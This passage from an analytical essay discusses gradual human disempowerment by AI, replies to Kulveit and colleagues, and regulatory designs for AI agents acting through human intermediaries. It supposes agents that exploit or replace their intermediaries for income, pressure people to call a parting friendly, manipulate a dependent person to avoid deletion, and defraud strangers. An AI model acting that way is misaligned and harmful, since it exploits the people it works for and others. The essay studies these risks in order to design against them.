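The hopeful reading may also hold only for a time. If an agent spares its intermediary because it needs her, it has less reason to do so once it needs her less. In the example of the two agents, the careful one did better when a replacement took six months, because the harsh one spent so much time without income. If either agent can earn $800 a month between intermediaries, the careful one averages $974 a month and the harsh one $1,080. The harsh one does better whenever an agent can earn more than about $574 a month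 alone.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, think and take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI replaced human labour and judgement, the systems could keep running while losing much of what makes them serve people.

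Most demand in the economy comes from consumers, who account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States and get most of their money from work. If AI did the work, people would lose those wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Redistribution would help people to live, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

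The part about culture compares ideas and practices to symbionts. Some spread like mutualists, by benefiting the people who adopt them, and others like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm they could do, because an idea or practice that badly weakened a community tended to disappear when the community lost out to its rivals. An ideology that AI systems could maintain and spread among themselves would not face that limit.

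This limit was never very strict. Like the avirulence hypothesis, it relies on whatever destroys its hosts eventually failing, and a practice can do great harm without ruining a community, as foot-binding did for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection imperfect. Their main point still holds, because even a weak limit is useful, and this one would have stopped the most destructive ideas.

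*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply that its author describes as rough notes, accepts that people would stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose power. Some people would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest for them. If AIs earned wages at all, competition from new copies might hold those wages near the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages heavily. Because people would hold the money, they would also decide which products and ideas sold. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The author guesses that power becoming concentrated among a few people, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to systems that do what their developers want.

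The reply's author sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital, because an owner can compete just as well by letting them make money for him without oversight. If so, the rule against AI ownership would put owners at little disadvantage, and fewer people would try to evade it than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But by the same argument, an owner could comply with the rule by holding the title to everything while understanding none of it. JURIST cites a warning from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, some forty years ago, that a company could one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. A person who contributes only a signature to that paperwork is very easy to replace, since almost any adult can sign.

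The reply also offers little comfort to people without assets, as its author concedes. The owner of a large share portfolio might remain a valuable host while the bookkeeper, whose income came from her skill, became dispensable. The suggestion that people will learn from others' visible failures works better for harms like bankruptcy than for false beliefs or a slow loss of skill.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out resistance, conflict and people's ability to organise. Expectations can change events before the technology does. A bank can fail because its customers believe that it will. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to displace people could set off a political reaction that redirects AI development. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats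 the public as passive. But a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes and protests. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while agents and their owners still need many people.

### Tying an agent to its intermediary's future

*Persona Parasitology* suggests changing conditions so that mutualists, the systems that are good for people, last longer and spread further. It adds that the hard part is telling which changes would do this and which would only reward evasion. Several designs could help for agents that work through human intermediaries.

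A regulator could register each agent to a named person and make it wait before working through anyone else. With a three-month wait, the careful agent in the example averages $930 a month and the harsh one $857, so the careful one now earns more. The wait would be much less effective against a developer who ran hundreds of copies through different people at once. It would also penalise a good agent whose intermediary had retired. Exempting agents that part from their intermediaries on friendly terms would solve that problem, but it would give agents a reason to pressure people into saying the parting was friendly.

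A stricter version would end the agent when the relationship ended, by deleting its memory and instructions. The agent could then gain nothing from replacing the person it depended on, much like a symbiont that can no longer infect new hosts. But it would lose everything if that person left, so it would have more to gain from both helping and manipulating them. Someone who believed that their agent was conscious might feel unable to leave, knowing that leaving would destroy it. They would need a way to leave through an independent office, without having to discuss it with the agent.

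Funding for new copies of an agent could also depend on how its intermediary fared later. The agent's developer might put half of the money in a locked account and release it after three years if an independent examiner found that the intermediary had no unexplained debts or legal trouble. This would reward patient agents and catch much of the harm that the intermediary could not detect at the time. But an agent that grew quickly on the other half might have spread widely before the first examination. The examiner would also need access to the intermediary's finances, and could easily overlook damage to her friendships or skills.

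A council like the one Ayrey planned could hold the agent's property and decide whether it continued. Its members should receive a fixed fee so that they don't profit from the agent's growth. They would also need a clear duty to the intermediary, because people who volunteer to be an AI's advocates may feel their first duty is to the AI. A council that fulfilled this duty could still protect the intermediary at the expense of strangers.

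The law could protect strangers by requiring the agent's earnings to go first into a fund that compensates them for their losses. The intermediary and the developer would share only what remained after a set period. In the worthless scheme example, the 1,000 investors could then recover most of their money before the intermediary received her $50,000. The fund would work for losses that people notice and can trace to the agent. But if the agent took $5 each from 24,000 people, few of them would bother to claim.
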